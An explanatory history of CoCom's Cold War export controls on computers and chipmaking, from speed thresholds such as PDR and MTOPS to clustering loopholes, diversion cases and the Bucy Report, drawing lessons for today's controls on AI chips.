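# CoCom's controls on computers and chipmaking, and what they predict for AI hardware controls

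## What was CoCom and how did it work?

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) was an informal committee through which the United States and its allies agreed on what not to sell to communist countries. It started work in Paris on January 1, 1950, and closed on March 31, 1994. Its members restricted weapons and nuclear materials but spent most of their time on civilian goods that an army could also use. By the 1970s, computers took up a large part of that work. CoCom is now often compared with the export controls that limit China's access to artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them.

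### Why the United States wanted joint controls

Before 1940 the US government had no legal means of stopping peacetime sales of militarily useful goods, and American firms sold almost anything to Japan until shortly before the two countries went to war. Congress gave the president the power to block such sales in 1940 and renewed it several times as a temporary measure. According to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* (1987), legislators debating renewal in 1949 recalled that Japan had used American goods against Americans, and they did not want to repeat the mistake with the Soviet Union. The Export Control Act of 1949 kept the wartime powers in force in peacetime.

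U.S. export law left a gap because it bound only American exporters, and Western Europe, which was recovering from the war, would soon make advanced industrial goods of its own. President Truman therefore sent Averell Harriman, the secretary of commerce, to Europe to ask for cooperation (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991, *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*). The Berlin crisis, the first Soviet atomic test and the communist victory in China made the talks more urgent.

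American officials did not expect the controls to cripple the Soviet economy. *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1950) enclosed an April 1950 memorandum that described trade controls as "a delaying tactic", since the Soviet Union traded little and had its own scientists, raw materials and labour. According to the memorandum, controls imposed by the United States alone would hurt American exporters without doing the Soviet Union much damage. It also recommended closer intelligence work on the bottlenecks in Soviet war industry, so that officials could pick the controls that would cause the most trouble.

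Military strategy soon gave the allies another reason to cooperate. The countries of NATO, the Western military alliance, could not afford to match the Soviet bloc in troops and tanks, and in December 1952 they decided to put the quality of their forces ahead of quantity. Wallerstein and Snyder argue that this decision locked the alliance into a policy of denying technology to the Soviet bloc, since better weapons are an advantage only while the other side lacks them.

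### Members, and why there was no treaty

The founding members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Japan had already promised the United States in September 1952 to embargo sales to China of everything on any international control list, according to a State Department cable, *The Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (1952). Spain joined in the 1980s, and The IT Law Wiki lists Australia among the 17 members at the end. Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Finland stayed out to protect their neutrality. Of these, Sweden and Switzerland mattered most because their firms made some of the goods on CoCom's lists. Both cooperated informally, but not always predictably.

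CoCom rested on a "gentlemen's agreement" to follow whatever licensing rules the members adopted unanimously, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a detailed account by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), then a research agency of the US Congress. The OTA doubted that the members had ever put this agreement in writing. Several European governments had doubted from the start that an embargo was legal, and publicity was awkward for them at home. When Washington proposed in May 1951 to publish the lists, France objected strongly, partly because of its coming elections, according to another cable, *The Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic Offices* (1951). West German officials were still making a similar point in 1979, when they told the OTA that a formal CoCom would probably collapse because other members, notably France, would not agree to acknowledge it publicly.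 They also thought the embargo would work less well if governments had to justify it openly in their parliaments.

CoCom could not punish anyone because it had no treaty behind it. Each government copied the agreed items into its own export law, licensed its own firms and prosecuted its own smugglers. If the other members refused a sale, a government could declare a "national interest exception" and allow it anyway, though members did this only about a dozen times in CoCom's first 30 years.

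American aid held the group together early on. In 1949 US aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe, imports plus exports, was about $1.8 billion. In the Battle Act of 1951, the US threatened to end aid to any country that shipped restricted goods to the Soviet bloc. It never carried out the threat, which soon lost force. By 1955 aid had fallen to about $2 billion and trade with Eastern Europe had grown to about $2.5 billion.

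### The three lists

CoCom kept a munitions list, an atomic energy list and an industrial list. Members seldom argued about the first two, because the purpose of a missile or a reactor was clear. Most disputes were about the industrial list, which covered dual-use items. These are products or technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as a computer that can run a steelworks' payroll and also calculate the path of a missile.

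The industrial list had three grades:

- International List I contained embargoed items. Members agreed not to sell them to communist countries unless the whole committee allowed a particular sale.
- International List II contained items that members could sell up to a fixed quantity or value.
- International List III contained items that members could sell freely, provided that the exporting government watched how the buyer used them and reported the sale to CoCom.

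The grades followed American practice. In May 1949 the United States already had a "1A" list of goods it mostly embargoed to Eastern Europe and a "1B" list of multi-purpose equipment it rationed, as the State Department explained in *The Secretary of State to the Consul General at Peiping (Clubb)* (1949).

An item qualified for the industrial list if it was used mainly to make or operate weapons, if it embodied unique know-how that would help an adversary make them, or if it would fill a gap in the adversary's military production that the adversary was unlikely to close soon by itself. The third criterion covered a great deal of ordinary industrial equipment.

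By the 1980s the members had replaced the simple grades with more detailed levels of review. Computers had their own entry, number 1565, and a machine's technical characteristics, including its speed, determined how much scrutiny it got. The most advanced models needed unanimous approval, while a government could license the simplest ones at its own discretion and report the numbers afterwards. Between those two levels were machines that the committee had promised to consider favourably and machines that required only 30 days' notice.

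### How the list grew and shrank

CoCom never published its lists. The researchers Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre used national lists and private interviews to estimate the number of embargoed items, and *Multilateral Export Control Policy* reproduces their figures.

| Date | Items | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 | Founding |
| January 1952 | 285 | Korean War |
| March 1954 | 265 | Before the first general review |
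| August 1954 | 170 | After that review |
| March 1958 | 181 | Before the second review |
| July 1958 | 118 | After that review |
| August 1965 | 161 | Partial regrowth |
| March 1976 | 149 | After the 1974–75 review |

The list more than tripled in just over two years, mostly because of the Korean War. The truce of July 1953 removed the main reason for such a long list, and by then the US government had concluded that adding items was bringing diminishing returns. The 1958 cut owed more to the allies. Time's *Cutting the List* described five months of argument, in which foreign businessmen complained that the embargo had not noticeably slowed Soviet industry and was making them lose markets. Time also reported that the members had lifted all quantity limits, although the OTA's 1979 description still included the quota grade.

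After 1958 the totals are a weaker guide to how strict the controls were. One entry could cover a single component or a whole class of machines, and members could tighten or loosen it by rewriting its technical description. The State Department's *Editorial Note* summarises one later annual review in which members deleted five items from the embargo list, added five others, and redefined or left unchanged another 44, so the total stayed the same.

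### One sale, step by step

Suppose a British manufacturer in the late 1970s wanted to sell a Polish steelworks a mainframe computer with American components.

The firm first applied to its own government for an export licence. The department in charge decided whether the machine needed one and consulted other interested ministries. It did this whether or not CoCom also had to agree, according to a British trade minister's statement to Parliament in Hansard (1984). The British government could refuse the licence without sending the case to CoCom. It could also approve the sale itself if the ministries supported it and the computer was modest enough to fall under national discretion.

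Selling a more powerful computer required an exception request, which asked CoCom to allow one sale of a listed item. Only a government could submit the request, so the firm depended on officials willing to argue its case. The request included the machine's specifications, the buyer and the intended use, and the delegates in Paris passed it to their capitals.

In Washington the request went to the State Department and then to a working group that also included the departments of Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury, with the CIA advising. These officials considered what the computer could do, who would use it, and whether Poland could buy something similar from a country outside CoCom. If they disagreed, the case went to more senior officials. Smaller countries had fewer experts of their own and often asked their industries for technical advice. This caused suspicion because it revealed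 a firm's planned sale to its competitors.

Delegates met every week to go through the requests. The committee was supposed to decide within 18 days, with an automatic two-week extension and further weekly extensions if the requesting country wanted them. Approval had to be unanimous, so any member could block a sale or ask for changes, such as a less powerful model or a restriction on who used the machine. The committee approved the great majority of requests, and computers were the largest class of requests by value.

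The committee's work was mostly careful drafting. In minutes that the CIA has since released, delegates considered a British text on small exports "of no consequence from a security point of view". The French delegate thought it clear and expected his government to accept it, the German delegate saw no substantive change, and the Canadian and Dutch delegates agreed.

Even with CoCom's approval, the British firm could still need permission from Washington. Under US re-export controls, American goods needed US permission again when someone resold them from another country. The United States also claimed this authority over foreign products with American components. It could therefore block the Polish sale either by vetoing it in CoCom or by refusing a re-export licence. None of the five large allies that the National Academies examined had similar rules for its own dual-use goods, and all five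 objected to the American ones.

Sales between Western countries also needed paperwork because of the risk of diversion, in which a controlled item reaches a forbidden user after a seemingly lawful sale. Before licensing a computer for export to another Western country, a government could ask for an import certificate, in which the buyer's government usually pledged that nobody would re-export the machine to the Soviet bloc. Members applied these checks unevenly. In 1987 the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* called the surveillance of sales to countries outside CoCom the weakest link in the system.

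CoCom members stopped granting exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan in 1979, though they still considered requests for Eastern Europe.

### Chokepoints and the stages of making a computer

These procedures were useful only if the buyer could not get the technology elsewhere. The historians John Krige and Mario Daniels write in *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* (2023) that controls work only if all the producers of a technology comply. Export controls are therefore strongest at a chokepoint, a stage of supply held by so few producers that their governments can deny it to others. They are weakest where there is foreign availability, meaning the target can get a comparable item from a supplier outside the controls. For example, an American embargo on a machine tool was nearly pointless if the target could buy an equally good Swiss one.

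A chokepoint could lie at several stages of computer production. Production begins with chipmaking equipment. Lithography tools use light to print circuit patterns onto a thin disc of silicon, other machines deposit and etch layers of material, and testing machines identify the chips that work. The finished chips include processors, which do the calculating, and memory chips, which hold data. A computer maker encloses the chips in protective packages, mounts them on circuit boards, and adds storage, a power supply and software.

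Denying a rival a finished computer deprives it of one machine. Denying it chips makes it harder to build computers at home, and denying it chipmaking equipment makes it harder to produce the chips. A lithography tool can make chips for years, so letting one through does more lasting damage than letting through one computer. But the equipment takes longer to benefit the buyer, who has to learn to run it and needs materials, spare parts and skilled staff.

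The binding stage is the one whose capacity currently limits total production. A factory with plenty of processors and too few memory chips will not ship more computers if it gets more processors. The binding stage need not be a chokepoint, since many countries may supply the scarce part. A control takes effect fastest at a stage that is both. The State Department had something close to this in mind in 1950, when it asked for better intelligence on Soviet bottlenecks.

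When CoCom began, there were no chips to control, and computers ran on vacuum tubes. By the mid-1980s, its members had added semiconductor manufacturing equipment to the list of goods they controlled.

### The end of CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet bloc broke up. In 1991 the members halved their list of controlled civilian technologies, a year after cutting it by a third, which let Western firms sell minicomputers, personal computers and workstations to the Soviet Union, according to the trade publication Tech Monitor. The Paris secretariat stopped overseeing national licensing at the beginning of 1994, and the members dissolved the committee on March 31. They kept its final control list in their national laws until they had a successor to CoCom.

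That successor was the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. It now has 42 participating states, including Russia and several other former targets of CoCom. Like CoCom, it has a common control list and no treaty, but it names no target countries, and no member can veto another's sale. Each government decides for itself what to license, and the members mainly exchange information about what they have sold or refused. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China, describes it as far looser than CoCom.

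Members, which include Russia but have never included China, must still agree unanimously to change the list, so Russia can block any change. In 2022 and 2023 it blocked proposals to add advanced chipmaking equipment, AI chips and quantum computers. The United States, the Netherlands, Spain and others then wrote the controls into their own laws.

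## How did CoCom decide which computers were too powerful to sell?

CoCom's members first controlled computer sales to communist countries in 1958, according to the historian Bingyi Gong's *Computers for China* (2025). Computers, which were item 1565 on the control list, had both civilian and military uses, so officials needed a technical property that would separate the machines they could safely sell from the rest. They came to rely mainly on calculating speed, which was easy to write into a rule. But no rule worked for long, because ordinary computers kept getting faster and buyers could join several permitted machines together.

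### The argument of December 1959

By the end of 1959, the United States and Britain had each proposed new wording for item 1565. CoCom's *Coordinating Committee Record of Discussion on Item 1565* (1960) documents the debate.

The American delegate argued that computers met all three criteria for an embargo. On military use, he said that the United States had built over 4,000 digital computers and that about two-thirds of them, by value, did military work. The Soviet Union faced similar military problems with only 400 computers, so he concluded that it must use the great majority of them for weapons and warning systems. On shortage, he pointed to Soviet publications that admitted production difficulties and to Soviet attempts to buy computers in the West. On know-how, he conceded that Soviet theory was often as good as Western theory, but said that designing a computer was very different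 from producing it in series. He cited a well-known Western manufacturer that had a superb design and access to the best components but still had no working prototype after years of work.

The evidence for a shortage was fairly direct, but the claim about military use was weaker because the delegate inferred it from American practice and had no count of what Soviet computers were used for.

The British delegate rejected the American text because it would embargo business computers. He quoted a British technical mission that had visited the Soviet Union in May 1959 and found far larger research groups in civilian automation than Britain had. The French delegate asked why CoCom should embargo equipment less advanced than the Soviet Union's own. He listed civilian uses, including railway traffic control and the development of colour film. The American delegate replied that his country's experts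 had found nothing in the Soviet Union worth learning, and that the Soviet bloc was trying to import all the European equipment it could get.

West Germany's delegate was more concerned with the drafting. He wanted a definition based on technical characteristics, so that a licensing official could tell at once whether a machine was under embargo. The American proposal moved in that direction but covered every type of computer Germany had made in the previous ten years. The British proposal used a cut-off date, which he thought unsuitable for countries whose computer industries had started late. He suggested looking for a solution in "operating speed".

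The committee kept the old definition for the time being, although the members agreed it was unsatisfactory. The American delegate asked governments not to take advantage of the delay by selling more computers to the bloc.

The same disagreement returned in the late 1960s. Gong writes that in November 1968 Britain proposed looser rules for computers that buyers did not intend to use for weapons or space work. The United States objected that communist countries might use sophisticated machines to develop nuclear weapons and improve missile delivery. By then, Washington had already begun to give way to allied pressure. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) dates an important easing of American policy to 1967.

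### Processing data rate

In the 1970s and 1980s, CoCom measured a computer's power by its processing data rate (PDR), an estimate of how many bits of instructions and data its central processor could handle each second. Vivian Lawrence wrote in *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"* (1989), a study for the US standards institute, that the definitions had evolved over the previous 15 to 20 years.

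Officials calculated one rate for whole-number arithmetic and another for floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large and very small numbers, and took the higher. In the 1980s the whole-number formula was:

PDR = (0.85 × *a* + 0.15 × *m* + 0.55 × *n*) ÷ (0.85 × *t*ₐ + 0.15 × *t*ₘ)

Here *a* and *m* are the lengths in bits of an addition instruction and a multiplication instruction, and *n* is the length of the numbers that the processor works on. The terms *t*ₐ and *t*ₘ are the times for one addition and one multiplication. The weights are based on the assumption that a typical program is 85 percent addition and 15 percent multiplication.

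Suppose a computer has 32-bit instructions, works on 16-bit numbers, adds in one microsecond and multiplies in five. The numerator is 40.8 bits and the denominator is 1.6 microseconds, so the PDR is 25.5 million bits per second. If the maker fits a faster multiplier that takes two microseconds, the denominator falls to 1.15 microseconds and the PDR rises to about 35.5 million, which would put the machine over a limit of 32 million.

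The formula came close to what the German delegate had asked for in 1959. A licensing official could take the execution times from the manufacturer's published figures and did not have to guess the buyer's intentions. But a PDR did not indicate how the buyer would use the machine, so governments added conditions on its use.

### Nixon's limits of 1974

In March 1974 President Nixon issued National Security Decision Memorandum 247, which set American policy on computer exports to communist countries. The text is in the CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976), a file of official papers. The memorandum raised the speed limit for fast-track sales from 8 million to 32 million bits per second. It ended the stricter American rules on computer exports to China, but kept tight restrictions on the technology for producing computers.

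Besides meeting the speed limit, a fast-track computer could have no more than 4.72 million bits of internal memory (about 590 kilobytes) and 12 magnetic tape drives. The memorandum also capped data flow to remote terminals at 9,600 bits per second. Faster machines needed individual review, and the United States would approve them only for "demonstrably peaceful applications".

Nixon could not change CoCom's rules alone, so the memorandum also ordered officials to prepare a position for the committee's 1974 review of its computer list. Under the American plan, a fast-track sale would go through these steps:

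1. The exporter's government assured CoCom that the buyer and the intended use were acceptable.
2. The buyer or its importing agency signed a promise to use the computer peacefully, let Western representatives into the computer room and report any significant change.
3. CoCom's approval became automatic 28 days after the government submitted the case.
4. After delivery, the seller's staff visited every month to check that the computer was still in the same place and doing the approved work. For the slower machines in the range they visited every three months.
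5. The seller reported on each visit to its licensing authority.

The plan made exporting easier because silence from other governments counted as consent. In return, the seller had to monitor the customer.

### Why the safeguards were weak

It was easy for a visitor to see whether a computer had moved, but harder to tell what it had calculated since the last visit, because a general-purpose machine can switch from oil surveys to weapons research by loading another program. The visitor also worked for the company that had sold the computer and probably hoped to sell another. Nixon's memorandum ordered further study of which safeguards were effective and affordable, so the government had adopted the visits before it knew how well they worked.

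In fiscal year 1975, only three professional employees at the Commerce Department handled 2,324 intelligence reports about possible violations involving all kinds of goods, according to a draft study in the same CIA file. The department checked goods after shipment 76 times that year. Its compliance staff could follow up tips from companies and other agencies but had no systematic way to discover deliberate diversion.

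The government also waived its own conditions. In 1974 the French subsidiary of Control Data, an American computer maker, agreed to sell China a Cyber 172 for processing seismic data from offshore oil exploration, in a deal worth $6.7 million. The Chinese refused on-site inspections. According to Gong, American officials first dropped the requirement for a formal end-user statement and accepted a letter with most of the same information. Control Data then offered to station a technician at the site for 18 months, with possible visits afterwards. The Chinese importer agreed in principle but would not give the technician unrestricted access to the computer.

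President Ford approved the sale in October 1976. In its memorandum, the White House acknowledged that the terms did not meet the safeguards in NSDM 247 and justified the exception on foreign policy grounds. The defense secretary had concluded that the sale would not add significantly to China's military strength if the remaining conditions applied. He may have been right, as seismic processing was a specific and plausible use. But a year earlier the government had refused to let Burroughs, another American firm, sell China a computer of similar sophistication. The Burroughs machine had a wider range of uses, and China would not accept the strict on-site safeguards that the sale would have required.

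### How the limits changed from 1984 to 1991

As computers improved and trade grew, more sales needed the committee's permission. The value of the computer exceptions that CoCom approved rose from $66 million in 1972 to $168 million in 1977, according to figures in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*. Inflation explains part of the increase.

The members agreed on a major revision in July 1984, and it took effect on January 1, 1985. It freed the smallest computers completely, including the Apple II and the Radio Shack TRS-80, as Lachica (1985), in *Controls on Exports Of Some Computers Are Lifted by U.S.*, reported. Mann (1985), in *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, described how the members would treat larger machines. The main bands were:

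| PDR, millions of bits per second | Treatment of a sale to the Soviet bloc |
|---|---|
| Below 2, with memory of at most 1.15 million bits | No licence needed |
| 5 to 15 | The exporting government decided and reported its sales monthly |
| 28 to 48 | Other members had 30 days to review the sale, and favoured approval if the buyer was suitable |
| 48 and above | Every member had to agree |

Officials in Washington disagreed about what the agreement meant. The Pentagon called 48 million a "red line" that effectively banned sales of faster mainframes. Commerce officials said CoCom had explicitly rejected a red line, but admitted that a threshold existed in practice. They were also unsure whether one country's objection could stop the sale of a computer rated between 28 and 48 million.

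The accord added tests that relied on verbal definitions as well as numbers. Members treated a computer more strictly if the maker had "ruggedized" it, meaning strengthened it for harsh conditions, or if users could reprogram it. They were more lenient if it was "embedded" in another product, such as a machine that needed a computer to work. Embedded computers were exempt up to 28 million bits per second if the product itself needed no licence. But a Commerce official warned that under one reading of "embedded", the exemption would cover nothing, because industry did not build products that way. The tests were meant to reflect aspects of military usefulness that speed did not measure, but they brought back the ambiguity that the German delegate had wanted to remove.

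The members soon cut the controls further, agreeing in January 1988 to free some less sophisticated computers. Lachica and Browning (1988) report in *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products* that the United States had already indicated it would let the Soviets buy most 16-bit machines, such as the IBM PC XT. Tech Monitor reported that from July 1990 firms could export most personal computers up to the level of Intel's 80386 processor with hardly any restrictions. The larger cut of 1991 freed 32-bit microcomputers, bigger machines such as Control Data's Cyber 960, and all dynamic-RAM chips, the usual main memory of a computer, but supercomputers stayed under close control.

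CoCom lifted its controls on the Apple II about eight years after it went on sale, and on the PC XT and the 80386 after about five. By then, each was a mass-market product.

### How long a speed limit lasts

The members had to keep returning to item 1565 because ordinary computers were getting faster. Suppose that an ordinary computer runs at a tenth of the limit and that the speed of new computers doubles every two years. Reaching the limit takes log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings, so new ordinary computers reach it in about 6.6 years.

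Nixon raised the limit fourfold, from 8 to 32 million bits per second. If the performance of ordinary computers doubled every two years, it would offset that increase in four years. To keep the limit at the same multiple of ordinary performance, officials would have to raise it by about 41 percent every year.

CoCom raised its limits far more slowly than computers improved. In 1974 the United States wanted individual review of computers above 32 million bits per second, and under the 1984 accord the strictest treatment began at 48 million. The second threshold was 50% higher, though the two are only roughly comparable. Five doublings in speed over that decade would have made new computers 32 times as fast.

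If a limit on computer performance is left unchanged, it becomes stricter every year, because more machines exceed it as computers get faster. This would suit a government that wanted the widest possible embargo. But officials then have to examine large numbers of ordinary computers, and more foreign firms can make computers above the limit.

### Foreign availability

The usual argument for raising a limit was foreign availability. Controls on the Apple II and similar machines were lifted in 1984 because manufacturers around the world already made and sold them. The Associated Press (1988) described a report predicting that countries outside the controls would become more important suppliers of computer technology to the Soviet bloc unless they joined an effective control effort.

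In May 1991, CoCom's members concluded that the fastest computers available outside their own countries reached 26 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second), according to Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998). A limit well below that would mostly have moved sales to suppliers outside CoCom.

Exporters complained that the foreign availability test came too late, because a firm could prove that foreign competitors existed only after losing customers to them. They wanted officials to predict when competing products would become available and lift controls before then. A joint American and Russian study in 1991 recommended looser controls on any computer model that had sold 100,000 units or more. Sales volume was a practical test because governments cannot keep track of so many machines.

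Exporters and supporters of the controls drew opposite conclusions from a dispute over India. Cray, the leading American supercomputer maker, applied in 1990 to sell India a machine. The deal collapsed in 1993, when India developed its own supercomputer and began marketing it against Cray's. Exporters called the case a horror story in which the controls had created a competitor. Supporters replied that India had to build its own machine because nobody else would sell it one, and that the delay had slowed its covert nuclear weapons work. Both accounts can be true, since the controls delayed India but also lost Cray a sale and gave India a reason to become a supplier.

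### Computers with several processors

PDR also had a problem that raising the limits could not fix. The measure dated from a time when a typical computer had one central processor, but by the late 1980s manufacturers were building machines with many.

If several processors shared a memory, officials took the PDR of the fastest and added 75 percent of the PDR of each of the others. If each processor had its own memory, officials rated each one separately, without adding the ratings together. Lawrence illustrated these rules with limits that had recently applied to China. A computer could qualify with a PDR of up to 100 million bits per second and a memory of up to 134.5 million bits, or with a PDR of up to 155 million bits per second and a memory of up to 72 million bits. The U.S. House of Representatives dates CoCom's more generous treatment of China to 1981.

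Her first machine had 16 linked processors, each with a PDR of 88 million and its own memory of 8 million bits. It passed because officials rated each processor separately. Her second machine was less powerful, with only two of the same processors, but they shared a memory of 80 million bits. Its PDR was 88 plus 75 percent of 88, or 154 million. That PDR was too high for one pair of limits, and the memory was too large for the other, so the machine failed.

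Lawrence found other faults in PDR. It favoured short numbers, although scientific work often needs long ones, and it ignored tasks other than arithmetic. Experts could also disagree about a machine's PDR. In an example from a Defense Department handbook, a different but reasonable reading of how the processor overlapped its operations cut the calculated execution time by 25 percent, which would raise the speed rating by a third.

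### MTOPS limits in the 1990s

Composite theoretical performance, measured in MTOPS, replaced PDR. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), officials first calculated how many million operations a processor could perform each second, then adjusted the result for the length of the numbers. An operation on 64-bit numbers counted in full, and one on 32-bit numbers counted as two-thirds of an operation.

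The new method did add up the performance of linked processors with separate memories, which solved the problem raised by Lawrence's 16-processor machine. The first processor counted in full, the 2nd to 32nd at up to 75 percent each, the 33rd to 64th at up to 60 percent, and the 65th to 256th at up to 45 percent. A hundred identical processors with fast links therefore scored about 60 times as much as one. Slower links generally lowered the score.

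The limits themselves rose quickly. CoCom closed in March 1994, so the later ones in this table are those of the United States.

| Date | MTOPS | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| May 1991 | 26 | Fastest computers that CoCom judged available elsewhere |
| Before February 1994 | 195 | American threshold for a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 260 | Exports to most countries needed no individual licence up to this speed |
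| February 1994 | 1,500 | New American threshold for a supercomputer |
| October 1995 | 2,000 | Limit for military buyers in Russia, China and some other countries |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | Limit for civilian buyers in the same countries |

In 1993 the Clinton administration announced a supercomputer threshold of 2,000 MTOPS, but when the rule appeared it had agreed on only 1,500 with Japan, the other main producer. Raising the threshold from 195 to 2,000 would have covered almost seven years of growth if speeds had doubled every two years. Yet by October 1995, according to Johnston, computers rated at 3,000 to 5,000 MTOPS already counted as mid-range. Manufacturers were adding more processors as well as making each one faster. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete.

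### Clustering

The MTOPS rule left out computers that users connected through an ordinary local network, because otherwise a large office full of desktop machines might have counted as a supercomputer. But this meant a buyer could purchase many computers below the limit and connect them after delivery.

Suppose a buyer connects a hundred computers, each just under the limit, and they lose half their combined speed because they have to exchange data and wait for one another. The cluster still runs at about fifty times the limit, although no single sale broke it. Even at 2 percent efficiency, it would run at about twice the limit.

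A cluster's efficiency depends on the work. A cluster that tests a thousand separate designs loses little, because each computer can work alone. A detailed simulation of an explosion may lose much more, because each part of the calculation constantly needs results from the others. Supercomputers therefore remained useful to weapons designers, but a limit on the speed of one machine no longer limited the total computing power a country could assemble.

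Controls on the fastest machines had worked better in the early 1980s because, according to Johnston, manufacturers built few supercomputers, the machines were large, and buyers needed the maker's help to keep them running. All three would have made it harder to buy one secretly. Ordinary workstations removed these obstacles. One industry group complained in 1993 that users could turn mid-range workstations into supercomputers by fitting boards with faster processors, like "a Lego set".

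According to reports in 1997, Chinese buyers had done much the same, ordering American computers of about 1,900 MTOPS, just under the limit of 2,000, and then adding boards that took them well over it. This expanded single machines, but it exploited the same weakness as clustering, because the limit applied to the computer at the time of sale.

In February 1997 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister, announced that his ministry had obtained computers from the American firm Silicon Graphics for the nuclear weapons laboratory Chelyabinsk-70. Press reports put their capability at about 4,500 MTOPS, above the 2,000 limit for a military buyer, and the firm had no export licence. The immediate failure was in checking the customer. Since 1995 the American rules had left it to exporters to judge whether a buyer was civilian, and Silicon Graphics said that the Russians had described the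 work as environmental science. Congress's auditors calculated that a cluster of the computers could reach 9,000 MTOPS, or possibly 14,000, which was also above the limit for civilian buyers. They did not report that the laboratory had built such a cluster.

By then the American government had also largely stopped checking. In January 1998, a Senate subcommittee's Republican majority reported that the government had done no check before licensing and no verification after shipment for any supercomputer sold to China, whereas Nixon's plan had called for monthly visits to much slower machines.

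Congress responded with a law, signed in November 1997, that required officials to review any sale above 2,000 MTOPS to Russia, China and certain other countries. The president also had to give Congress 180 days' notice before raising that limit. If speeds double every two years, new computers become about 19 percent faster during that wait. The Senate later held a hearing on a proposal, supported by computer exporters, to shorten the notice period. In the early 2000s the government raised another control level from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in a single step.

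In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with a measure based on trillions of floating-point operations per second, following an agreement among the Wassenaar members (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006). James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, says the MTOPS limits failed because of clustering and because chips kept improving. He expects today's limits on AI chips to face similar problems.

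## Why did the controls move from finished computers to chipmaking?

Well before clusters undermined the speed limits, American officials had begun to worry less about which computers the Soviet bloc could buy than about whether it could learn to make its own. In 1974 they loosened the limits on finished computers but kept tight restrictions on what was needed to make them. In 1976 a Pentagon task force argued that manufacturing knowledge mattered more than almost any product, and in 1979 Congress wrote the task force's advice into law. The task force had expected the change to shorten the control lists, but the controls grew.

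### One machine or a lasting supply

A production line is worth far more to a buyer than a single computer. If a line makes 200 computers a year for ten years, the seller has in effect supplied 2,000 computers. If the buyer's engineers also understand why the line works, they can build a second one or adapt the first to make a better model.

The argument for controls is stronger at earlier stages of production, because a chip factory can supply makers of missiles and radars as well as computer makers. Controlling chips also makes up for a weakness of the speed limits. Buyers can get around those limits by linking slower computers into a cluster, but every computer in the cluster still needs chips.

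How long the benefit lasts depends on the buyer's engineers. Suppose a country is six years behind and buys a line that makes the seller's latest chips. It needs two years to get the line running, so by then it is two years behind. If its engineers then improve the process as fast as the seller's do, the country stays two years behind. If they can only run the line as delivered, the gap widens by a year every year, and after four years the country is six years behind again.

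### What Nixon's memorandum held back

NSDM 247, a 1974 memorandum, raised the fast-track speed limit fourfold, but according to the text in the CIA file, the United States would continue to restrict production facilities and the means to design, develop and produce computers. The same restriction covered storage devices, displays, high-speed memories and electronic components.

An annex set out the exceptions, which were mostly for mechanical parts. A Western firm could teach a communist factory to make the drive mechanism of a magnetic disk unit, but not the magnetic heads or the disk surfaces. Design technology and the technology for making special tools and test equipment stayed under embargo. Computers that a communist factory built with Western production technology could have a processing data rate of at most 8 million bits per second. The fast-track limit for finished computers sold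 by the West was four times as high.

In December 1976, William Gorog, who ran the White House's Council on International Economic Policy, wrote to the CIA that the policy had ruled out exports of integrated-circuit equipment and computer manufacturing know-how to the Soviet Union. He asked the agency to collect more intelligence on Soviet attempts to get both secretly.

### The Bucy Report

The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) made the fullest case for this approach. It is usually called the Bucy Report after the task force's chairman, J. Fred Bucy, an executive vice president of the chipmaker Texas Instruments. Four subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices, which include chips. Gordon Moore of Intel sat on the solid-state subcommittee.

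The task force was mainly interested in "design and manufacturing know-how", which it described as the detail of how to do things. Grotegut (1989), in *International Technology Transfer*, quotes Bucy's definition: "Technology is not science and it is not products." By this definition, the physics of silicon is science, a memory chip is a product, and the technology is the set of temperatures, timings and corrections that lets a factory make working chips.

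The task force wanted officials to concentrate on three kinds of export:

- detailed design and manufacturing information, especially when the seller also taught the buyer how to use it
- "keystone" equipment for manufacturing, inspection or testing
- products that came with advanced instruction in operating, applying or maintaining them

A keystone machine completes a production line. If a factory has general-purpose furnaces, pumps and cleaning equipment but cannot print fine circuit patterns, another furnace adds nothing to its output of advanced chips, while a suitable lithography tool makes the whole line useful. The task force thought computer-controlled processing and test machines were often keystones because they were fast and precise and could switch between products.

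### Why teaching mattered most

The subcommittees ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by how well they worked. The table gives a selection.

| Rank | Way of transferring technology |
|---|---|
| 1 | Turnkey factory, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run |
| 2 | Licence with extensive teaching |
| 3 | Joint venture |
| 5 | Training in high-technology areas |
| 6 | Processing equipment with know-how |
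| 11 | Processing equipment without know-how |
| 14 | Products without operating and maintenance data |
| 17 | Trade exhibits |

The methods near the top required the most active help from the seller. The buyer asked for specific information, tried it, ran into new problems and asked again, usually for several years. By contrast, the task force thought that engineers could rarely discover current manufacturing methods by taking a finished product apart.

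It also warned about channels that licensing officials might not notice. American consultants could help set up production in communist countries, and citizens of those countries could train in American laboratories. Some Americans were becoming partners in foreign firms that passed on embargoed technology.

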